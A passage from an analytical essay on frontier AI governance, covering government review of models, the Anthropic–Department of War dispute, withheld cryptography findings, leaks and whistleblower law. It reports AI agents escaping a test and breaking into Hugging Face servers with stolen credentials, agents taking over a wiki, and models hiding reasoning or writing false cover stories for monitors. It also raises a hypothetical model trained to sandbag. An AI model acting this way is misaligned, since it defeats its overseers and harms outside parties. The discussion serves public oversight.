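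The government also wants to use the models it is vetting. On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that this guidance also requires the agencies to use AI lawfully. But an agency that hopes to use a model it is reviewing has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer also has a reason to accept the agency as a customer, because it needs the agency's approval.

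Collecting sensitive material in government computers also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target model details and data about cyber threats. A review meant to prevent misuse may therefore make some thefts more likely if it sends information about every leading model to the same few offices.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold. If it published the names of everyone with early access to Mythos, spies would know whom to hack. Officials could instead show the names to members of Congress from both parties in confidence. The reasons for secrecy don't apply to the procedure for choosing partners, the grounds on which officials may delay a release or the legal authority for doing so, because publishing these rules wouldn't help anyone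 steal or misuse a model. In the break-even model, publishing them would lower the risk from the holder and barely change the risk from outsiders, so the government should have to justify keeping them secret.

The present arrangement may become harder to replace the longer it lasts. One article that Protect Democracy submitted to the court warns that a process based on White House discretion "will harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". Companies will build their release plans around it, officials will get used to deciding, and a later president who is less careful or less honest will inherit the practice without having to ask Congress for it.

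On the evidence so far, the government is a better gatekeeper than the companies in that outsiders have some legal means of questioning it. It is also more dangerous if it goes wrong, because it has police, prosecutors and an army as well as the models. The 2026 arrangement gave it most of the power of a licensing authority without the published standards, appeals and reports to a legislature that such authorities usually have.

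### Anthropic and the Department of War

Months before the executive order, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) were in dispute over whether a company could limit how the government used its model. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department objected, and from February the administration moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence work.

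Anthropic sued in March, accusing the government of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation" in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company also stressed its usefulness, describing Claude as the only frontier model on the department's classified systems and reportedly the one its staff used most. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), written for Protect Democracy, likewise treats the episode as retaliation against a company for its red lines. According to Conner, the administration was still in federal court over the designation in August.

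A defence ministry has a serious argument against limits set by its AI supplier. Congress decides what surveillance is legal, and elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law. If a supplier adds its own prohibitions, a few executives overrule them on a question of national defence. Commanders also can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object partway through.

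Anthropic's case is strongest where the law has fallen behind the technology. Many limits on surveillance have been practical, because no agency could employ enough people to read everyone's messages and follow everyone's movements. An AI system could do much of that work, so a use of AI might be legal mainly because legislators never expected it to be possible. A supplier that refuses to help gives them time to decide whether to allow it. Refusing to sell something for a particular purpose also differs from governing, because the government can still buy it elsewhere.

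In this case the government did buy elsewhere, as OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. It is therefore hard to see how Anthropic had taken over public authority. Its limits were also a weak check, since a rival could make them irrelevant within a day. If every capable company had insisted on the same limits, they would have restrained the government far more, but the democratic objection would also have been stronger, because a few private firms would in effect have been writing military law.

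How a company imposes its limits therefore matters. Anthropic asked for terms in a contract, which the department could read, reject or take to Congress. If a company accepted the contract but secretly trained its model to do poor work on operations the company disliked, it would replace public authority with its own, and the department might not find out until the model failed.

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to sign, but punishing the supplier for asking for them is different, because other companies will notice. Sharing control of a model between two holders makes abuse less likely only if either can refuse, and a company's power to refuse is worth very little if the government can ruin the company for using it. A court that protected Anthropic from retaliation would preserve that power without forcing the department to buy anything.

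The dispute also makes the June export controls harder to judge. The government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict its best models while fighting the company in court. A grudge can't explain the whole policy, because two weeks later officials also restricted GPT-5.6, whose maker, OpenAI, had signed the contract they wanted. But officials sent Anthropic a directive and OpenAI only a request. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether they treated the two differently because of the models or because of the companies. If the officials had good reasons, clear rules would have helped them too.

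### The cryptography findings

By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government were together keeping information about cryptographic weaknesses secret. The companies had promptly told the government about the weaknesses they found, then consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The government made the first public statements, on 2 December, and they were hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement three days later.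 By then, people online were speculating that banks and large parts of the internet might be days or weeks from exposure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

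Almost everyone gains from the secrecy at first, because defenders can protect themselves without knowing the details of the attack. They already have replacements in the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA can tell a bank to switch to them without telling it what is wrong with its old system.

Some people gain more than others, however. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their own systems are most exposed and can move those first. A bank that doesn't know this about its own systems has to guess or replace everything at once. Bitcoin owners can't tell whether the findings affect the mathematics behind their transaction signatures, and anyone who does know could profit.

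The NSA may gain the most, since its work includes reading foreign communications. A weakness that only a few Americans understand could be very useful to the agency until the rest of the world switches, and perhaps afterwards, if the weakness also exposes messages the agency recorded earlier. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the findings this way, and its call for everyone to switch quickly would reduce its opportunity to do so. But the companies gave a spy agency knowledge that most of the people at risk don't have, including the citizens of every other country.

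The secret probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. The companies warn that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each month that somebody else found the same weakness, the secret would have about a 54% chance of lasting a year and about a 29% chance of lasting two. As those odds fall, secrecy becomes less likely to protect people from attackers and more likely to just keep them uninformed.

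Anthropic did publish other research that found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. CyberScoop reports that those weaknesses weren't serious enough to make anyone stop using the algorithms, and the NSA hasn't announced plans to abandon the one it is adopting. Publishing let other cryptographers examine the work. The withheld findings concern systems that people rely on now, so the companies had a better reason to keep them secret, but the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking the companies' claim that the danger isn't immediate.

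Checking may become harder, because both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover internal and commercial models, so they should restrict employees too. But the companies could presumably lift them for their own researchers, while an independent cryptographer trying to assess the problem could no longer count on help from the best AI tools.

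Secrecy on these terms is easy to justify for a few months, but much harder without an end date. Researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer, but the companies could still commit to naming the affected algorithms by a set date, or sooner if someone else found the weakness. They could let a few independent cryptographers, including some from outside the United States, examine the findings in confidence and report publicly on whether the official account of the danger is fair. The NSA could promise not to exploit the weakness in the meantime, though outsiders would have trouble verifying that.

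The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings now. A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a document, which matches only that document and reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the findings came out, anyone could check them against the fingerprint and see what the companies had known in December, as long as the fingerprint didn't depend on the mathematics the companies had broken.

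## Leaks as a check on those in control

Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who knows which cryptographic algorithms are weak could end the secrecy by sending one message to a reporter. Bitcoin owners would learn whether they were at risk, but attackers would also learn which algorithms to target. The companies have good reason to forbid that message, but a ban on discussing anything confidential with outsiders also stops an employee from revealing that her manager faked a safety test.

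### Leaks, theft and permission

A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure by an insider, whatever the motive. An engineer who gives a journalist a document has leaked it, whether out of conscience or only to embarrass a colleague. Linwei Ding stole Google's files rather than leaking them, because he copied them to use himself.

*Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing to someone who could act on it. A researcher who tells a newspaper about a faked test is both leaking and blowing the whistle. If she tells the company's board instead, she is blowing the whistle but not leaking, because the board is entitled to know.

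Companies also disclose a lot on purpose. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. The public learned something about the strength of Anthropic's internal models, presumably without anyone breaking a rule.

A disclosure is a leak if it is made without permission, but it can be unclear what is permitted. If a company tells a researcher to help outside investigators but doesn't tell her what she may reveal, she can't be sure whether a frank answer is part of her job or a leak.

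### Capabilities and information

The content of a leak usually matters more than whether anyone authorized it. A *capability leak* gives the recipient something to use, such as model weights, a working attack or a training method. An *information leak* reveals what a holder has done or what risks it is taking.

A capability leak, such as a leak of model weights, lets the recipient run the model without anyone's help. If the leak is instead information, such as the fact that a company secretly switched off its safety filters, the recipient can't do much without persuading a regulator, a court or the company's customers to act, and they may decide that the leaker was wrong. In the break-even model, capability leaks mostly raise the chance of misuse by outsiders, while information leaks mostly lower the chance of abuse by the holder.

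The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is the best-known capability leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of these language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, and within days hobbyists had a small version running on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't recall the ones on private computers. The leak did little known harm, since the models were weak by the standards of 2026, and Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July. The leak also did little to restrain Meta, because people learned almost nothing about the company's conduct except that it had guarded the files loosely.

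A leaker might publish a model's weights to end its holder's exclusive access. This might even be justified if a chief executive were about to seize power with a model that nobody could match. But exposing the plot to legislators and rival companies would probably do more to stop it, without giving anyone else the model. After a leak, the executive would still have the data centres, and every criminal group with enough hardware would have the model permanently.

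Some documents reveal capabilities and information together:

| What gets out | What a hostile reader can do alone | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and train away its refusals | Test the model |
| The name of a weak encryption algorithm | Concentrate on finding the weakness | Tell banks to replace the algorithm |
| A report on how an AI agent escaped from a test, including the method | Copy the method | Investigate the company and warn others |
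| The same report without the method | Very little | Investigate the company |
| Staff doubts about an unreleased model | Very little | Question the executives |

A careful leaker can remove the method from the escape report, but she can't make the name of the algorithm safe by editing, because it helps both attackers and defenders. In that case, her choice of recipient matters more. She could tell a banking regulator in confidence, which would help many of the people at risk without informing every attacker.

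After a leak in September 2026, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor. Monitoring here means reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, to catch misconduct. This leak is harder to classify, because regulators would want to know that a leading model was becoming harder to monitor, but a rival might take the same article as a reason to try the technique. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, deny being the source and write that the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They don't explain how, but companies are presumably less willing to give up a technique once they hear that a competitor is using it.

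### What theorists of state secrecy say

Most of the theory of leaks concerns governments. Political theorist Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) starts from the problem that a state needs some secrets but can use secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Legislators and judges are supposed to prevent that, but they often know only what the executive tells them and are poorly placed to judge its claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Even if legislators do see the secrets, citizens can't tell whether they are doing their job, because the oversight is secret too. Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures are often the only credible check left.

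At a US Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it didn't, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from telling the public. The public found out three months later, because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given reporters a secret court order for the call records of Verizon's customers. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme was illegal, and Congress ended it. Snowden's disclosures about how the NSA spied on foreign targets are harder to defend, because the targets could use them to escape surveillance that American law allowed.

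Sagar doesn't trust leakers much. He thinks an official may be justified in breaking secrecy if she has clear evidence of wrongdoing, doesn't endanger the public disproportionately and reveals no more than she has to. Ideally she would also give her name, so that people could judge her motives. But most officials stay anonymous because they fear retaliation, so the public can't easily tell a conscientious leaker from one with a grudge.

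In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen asks why the US government condemns leaks so loudly but punishes so few. He counts only about a dozen prosecutions for leaking to the media in almost a century. He argues that the government tolerates leaks because they are useful to the people in charge. Senior officials often give reporters secret information to promote a policy, which Pozen calls *planting*. If unauthorized leaks stopped, everybody would know that each anonymous story came from the top, and nobody would believe the plants. Tolerating some leaks also makes the public more willing to accept a large system of secrecy.

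Pozen's argument is a reason not to assume that an organisation is accountable because it leaks. If an AI company lets executives hint at an unreleased model's capabilities but forbids researchers to mention its faults, its rule on leaks serves partly to manage publicity.

The most common objection to leaks is that nobody elected the leaker. A junior official who publishes a secret programme overrides people whom voters chose. This is a strong argument against capability leaks, because no election can undo the publication of a weapon design. It is weaker against information leaks, which inform voters, courts and legislators but leave them to decide what to do. It is weaker still when the leak comes from a company, since voters didn't choose its executives either.

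A leaker's account may also be partial or wrong. An engineer who sees only one part of a project may find an alarming test result and not know that another team has already fixed the fault. But the holder has the rest of the records and can publish what she left out. If it refuses, people have to weigh two partial accounts, which is still better than having only the holder's.

I find it harder to answer the objection that leaks fail against the best-kept secrets.

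Leaks are a better check on a large organisation's routine misconduct than on a small group planning something drastic, because a leak is less likely when fewer people know. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has an independent 0.3% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 95% if 1,000 people know, about 6% if 20 people know, and less than 1% if only three executives know. Every leak also gives the holder a reason to tell fewer people next time, and companies will need to tell fewer people anyway as AI systems take over more of their research.

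### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

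On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI didn't name the organisation. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company also said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

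The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also published. Their accounts of what happened, in the letter and in posts of their own, differ from person to person:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation |
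| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. But it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

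OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, but the two sides disagree about whether that was the real reason it dismissed them. Balesni wrote on X that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News. OpenAI rejects that account. The two sides also disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say staff had to work out the limits as the investigation went on. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general policy on sensitive information but no settled policy on what METR could see. The public doesn't know what information the researchers shared, who received it or what the policies said. There are also rumours about a board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

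OpenAI may have a good case that it can't make in public without describing what it wants to protect. A plan of its network would help a hacker, and a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than OpenAI. An employee who sends such a plan to well-meaning evaluators may also be giving it to anyone who has hacked their email. But OpenAI could publish the rule it says the researchers broke. The oversight bodies that received the letter could also examine the evidence in confidence and announce whether each researcher had broken a written rule.

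Until someone does that, the dismissals may discourage staff from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired can protect her own job only by avoiding all such conversations. The researchers say this is already making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI had a similar dispute with its safety staff two years earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had checked a document about safety for sensitive material, then sent it to three outside researchers for comment.

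Politicians soon took up the new case. Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. "Whistleblowers" may be the wrong word, since none of the three says they were exposing wrongdoing. Korbak and Balesni describe ordinary work with outside experts, and Wang describes a mistake. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors.

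Critics of OpenAI see the dismissals as part of a pattern. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until outside investigators found it. The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but the delays are a separate matter from their opinion of the dismissals.

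However, outsiders discovered both of those incidents because the agents had entered their systems, not because of a leak. Leaks are most valuable for exposing conduct that may have no outside victim to notice it, such as a company planting a secret loyalty in a model or letting its executives use one without logs.

Staff can also restrain a company by objecting openly. Curi describes researchers so scarce that executives have to listen to them. They helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and kept their jobs. Open dissent is easier to judge than an anonymous leak, because everyone knows who is speaking.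 But it works only for matters that staff may discuss in public, and researchers will have less leverage if AI systems can replace them.

### A rule that permits ordinary safety work

Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Suppose an evaluator investigating an escape asks a company's researcher how the agents got from the test network to the internet. A full answer would include a network plan, which a thief could use, and would reveal that somebody ignored a warning, which the management might prefer to hide. A good rule has to protect the network plan without letting the management hide the ignored warning.

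The rule could name the organisations and the employees who may talk to them, and sort information by how a hostile reader could use it. The researcher could never send out weights, passwords or working attacks. She could show the evaluator the network plan on a company computer that kept a record, but she couldn't email it. She could discuss the ignored warning freely, because a thief couldn't use it.

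Some material won't fit any category, so she also needs somebody to ask. That person shouldn't report to the managers under investigation, and should have to answer within, say, two days. Otherwise the company could stop an inquiry by never replying.

The company should also separate mistakes from misconduct. If an employee can lose her job for promptly reporting that she opened the wrong email, the next employee who makes that mistake will keep quiet, and the company will know less about its own security. Before dismissing anyone, the company should give them written reasons and a chance to respond, and it shouldn't punish people under a rule it wrote afterwards. The same limits should apply to executives who talk to investors and reporters.

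This would take up some of the security team's time, but it wouldn't make stealing a model much easier. A determined spy could pretend to be confused about the categories, but could do the same under a vague rule, which also gives honest staff no way to show they followed it.

### What the public learned from Axios

Mills's Axios report of 24 November gave some of the reasons many staff had doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models. Her sources, who numbered more than two dozen, said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

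Readers can't check most of this. Mills doesn't name the sources or say how many worked at each company, and "many" employees could mean fifty or a thousand. The article doesn't describe the tests in which models proved hard to contain, so an outside expert can't judge whether a model tried to deceive its monitors or the monitoring was just poor. Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one, but the advantage shrinks if most heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues.

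The sources' motives are also unclear. Some may want to build support for a pause. The story could also have been planted, in Pozen's sense, because calling models too powerful to release advertises their power, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. But a company would be unlikely to plant the claim that its executives were out of touch with the risks.

The companies' replies make the report more credible, because in the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies having trouble controlling its models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

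If stricter leak prevention had silenced the sources, the public would still have known from Anthropic's risk report and the mathematical proofs that the companies had stronger models in reserve. But it wouldn't have known how many of the people closest to those models doubted that anyone could control them, or that some wanted to stop training. Legislators would have had less reason to ask the executives about either view. The extra secrecy would have protected very little, because nothing in the article would help a thief copy a model or a rival build one.

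## Whistleblowing and its legal protection

The employees who spoke to Mills stayed anonymous. An employee who gives her name and takes evidence to an authority can do more to restrain her employer, but she also has more to lose, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign sweeping agreements to stay silent or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the agreements would have barred people from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts.

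Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later wrote against training AGI in secret, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They criticized confidentiality agreements and said that ordinary whistleblower laws leave a gap, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

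OpenAI's promise covered only its own contracts, and any other company could still write similar ones. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

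### What has to go right

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company is tidying up user accounts and finds that a senior executive's account can use a guardrail-free version of the company's best model without leaving a log. She has no evidence that he has misused the account, and no law clearly forbids it.

She can restrain him only if she sees the account, recognises that it matters, and finds someone she can safely tell, who believes her and can act. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen about 33% of the time. If secrecy cut the chance of her seeing the account to 20%, the overall chance would fall to about 8%. A law that then made reporting perfectly safe would raise it only to about 10%.

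| What has to happen | Secrecy | Compartments | Automation of staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the problem | Few people know the model exists | Each person sees one part of the work | AI agents handle the accounts and code that staff used to handle |
| She recognises it | She can't compare it with a published rule | Her part looks harmless on its own | She reads a summary that omits the odd detail |
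| She has a safe recipient | She doesn't know who may hear the secret | So few people knew that the company can guess who reported | The few remaining staff are easy to identify |
| The recipient believes her | She can't take documents with her | She can't explain the parts she never saw | No colleague can confirm her account |
| The recipient can act | The authority can't discuss the evidence openly | It has to piece the story together | Staff have less power to back it up by refusing to work |

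Restricting who can see information can make an anonymous report pointless, because it leaves fewer people who could have written it. If 400 engineers can see the list of accounts, any of them might have written the report, but if only four can, the executive can identify the writer by remembering which of them asked about the account last week.

Automation can remove witnesses even if nobody is trying to hide anything. An engineer who writes training examples herself may notice that some of them make the model favour the chief executive. If AI agents write a million examples and she checks fifty, she will probably miss the ones that do this. Whistleblower law can't fix this because it protects only people who have something to report.

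### Three sets of rules

In September 2025, California enacted a whistleblower law written for AI companies, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has been before Congress since May 2025, when senators from both parties introduced it. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is an older, general law, but it has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act only since August 2026.

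| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees can report violations of law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and others whose work EU law covers |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of law | Violations of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and weaknesses that could let someone steal a model | Breaches of the AI Act |
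| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the reporter or the problem | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company who can deal with it | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| Confidentiality agreements | Can't block a protected report | Can't waive the right to report | Can't waive the protection |
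| Remedies | Damages, legal fees and a court order to stop retaliation while the case runs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

### SB 53 and the engineer

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The engineer may not know whether her employer has done so, because companies often keep that figure secret. She also has to work out whether she is responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a court could decide this category covers anyone who works on information security, or only a specialist safety team. The category clearly excludes most contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill before passing it.

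Even if the law covers her, the danger she has found may not count. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
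- by evading the control of its developer or user

If the executive ordered the model to shut down a power grid, he would be supervising it, so the attack wouldn't fit the second category. LawAI confirms that the definition leaves out cyberattacks, murder and theft that a human directs, however large. The engineer can report the risk that the model will attack people by itself, but not the risk that her boss will tell it to. This is the law's most serious gap in covering abuse by a holder. She could still argue that he might use the model to make a biological weapon, but she has no evidence that he wants one.

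She has a better argument if the company's safety framework promises to log all use of its models. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the secret account would then violate the law, and any employee may report that violation. Her protection thus depends partly on what her employer chose to promise. The company could remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

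A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, but not reports in which they are accused. That exception keeps the executive from reading the report if he is an officer or director, but he could still guess who wrote it.

If the company fires her, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Without such a rule, an employer can usually give another reason that is hard to disprove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination,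 which she denies.

California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, and a court can stop the retaliation before the case ends, so the fine isn't the main deterrent.

### An early lawsuit

An engineer's lawsuit against xAI shows why it matters whether the law protects people who report dangers that aren't yet illegal. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Devin Kim studied Grok's racial and political biases and warned managers for months that it could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, the xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025, shortly before he was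 due to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks later, so Kim is suing under older law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. He has to argue that xAI's neglect would break laws on weapons and consumer protection, among others. Under SB 53, if his job made him a covered employee, he could have relied on the danger of biological weapons without arguing that a law would be broken. The act's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't have helped with his complaints about bias.

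The complaint gives only Kim's side. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its owner, SpaceX, didn't immediately comment when he sued in June 2026. A better measure of SB 53 should come in 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual reports on the disclosures that covered employees make.

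### The federal bill

The federal bill would suit the engineer better because it has no threshold of 50 casualties and applies whether a human or a model is in charge of the attack. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the two texts, gives the example of chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee's report of this would probably fall short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but could meet the federal bill's standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health.

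She could argue that unlogged access to a model that can attack a power grid is such a danger. If the account also let someone copy the weights, she could report it as a security weakness, since a spy who hijacked the account could steal the model.

The bill covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so the company's best defence would be that it had responded. It might say that a lawyer had reviewed the account and approved it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words, because an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. The phrase does protect a company that is already fixing a fault when an impatient employee reports it. But the employee often can't tell whether anyone is fixing it, so deleting the phrase seems right.

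Gitau and colleagues also want to close gaps in the bill that matter especially at AI companies. The median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. The bill's remedy of double back pay may not cover equity that an engineer has yet to earn. The bill also doesn't protect the immigration status of employees on work visas, who might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

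The engineer can't rely on the bill yet. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 its lead sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it its best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve these proposals. Congress was debating the defence bill as late as early December.

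### Protection in the EU

If the engineer had the same job in Paris under a French contract, the Whistleblowing Directive could protect her. It covers a wider range of people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and relatives who might face retaliation for a report. It also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if no rule explicitly forbids it.

She would still have to connect the account to the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the safety chapter of a code of practice for complying with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that signatories must protect their models against insiders as well as outside thieves (Kodama and Chen, 2026). An executive's unlogged account looks like a breach of that duty. But the Act excludes models used only for research and development before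 they go on the market, so the company could argue that its internal model was exempt. That argument would be weaker if the model was a version of one it already sold in Europe.

The Californian engineer can't use the Directive, because her contract isn't under EU law. She can send a report to the European AI Office through its online tool. Companies that signed the code have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks learned while working for the company. It's unclear how she would enforce that promise in a Californian court.

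So the engineer has no dependable protection today unless her employer's own framework or public statements forbid the account. She also can't safely go to the press or a nonprofit. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation, the kind OpenAI accused three researchers of making in 2026. The EU protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

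### Secrets and mistaken reports

Companies have good reason to want limits on who may receive a report. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring one employee who could copy them. Such a law could also protect people who published instructions for dangerous uses of a model.

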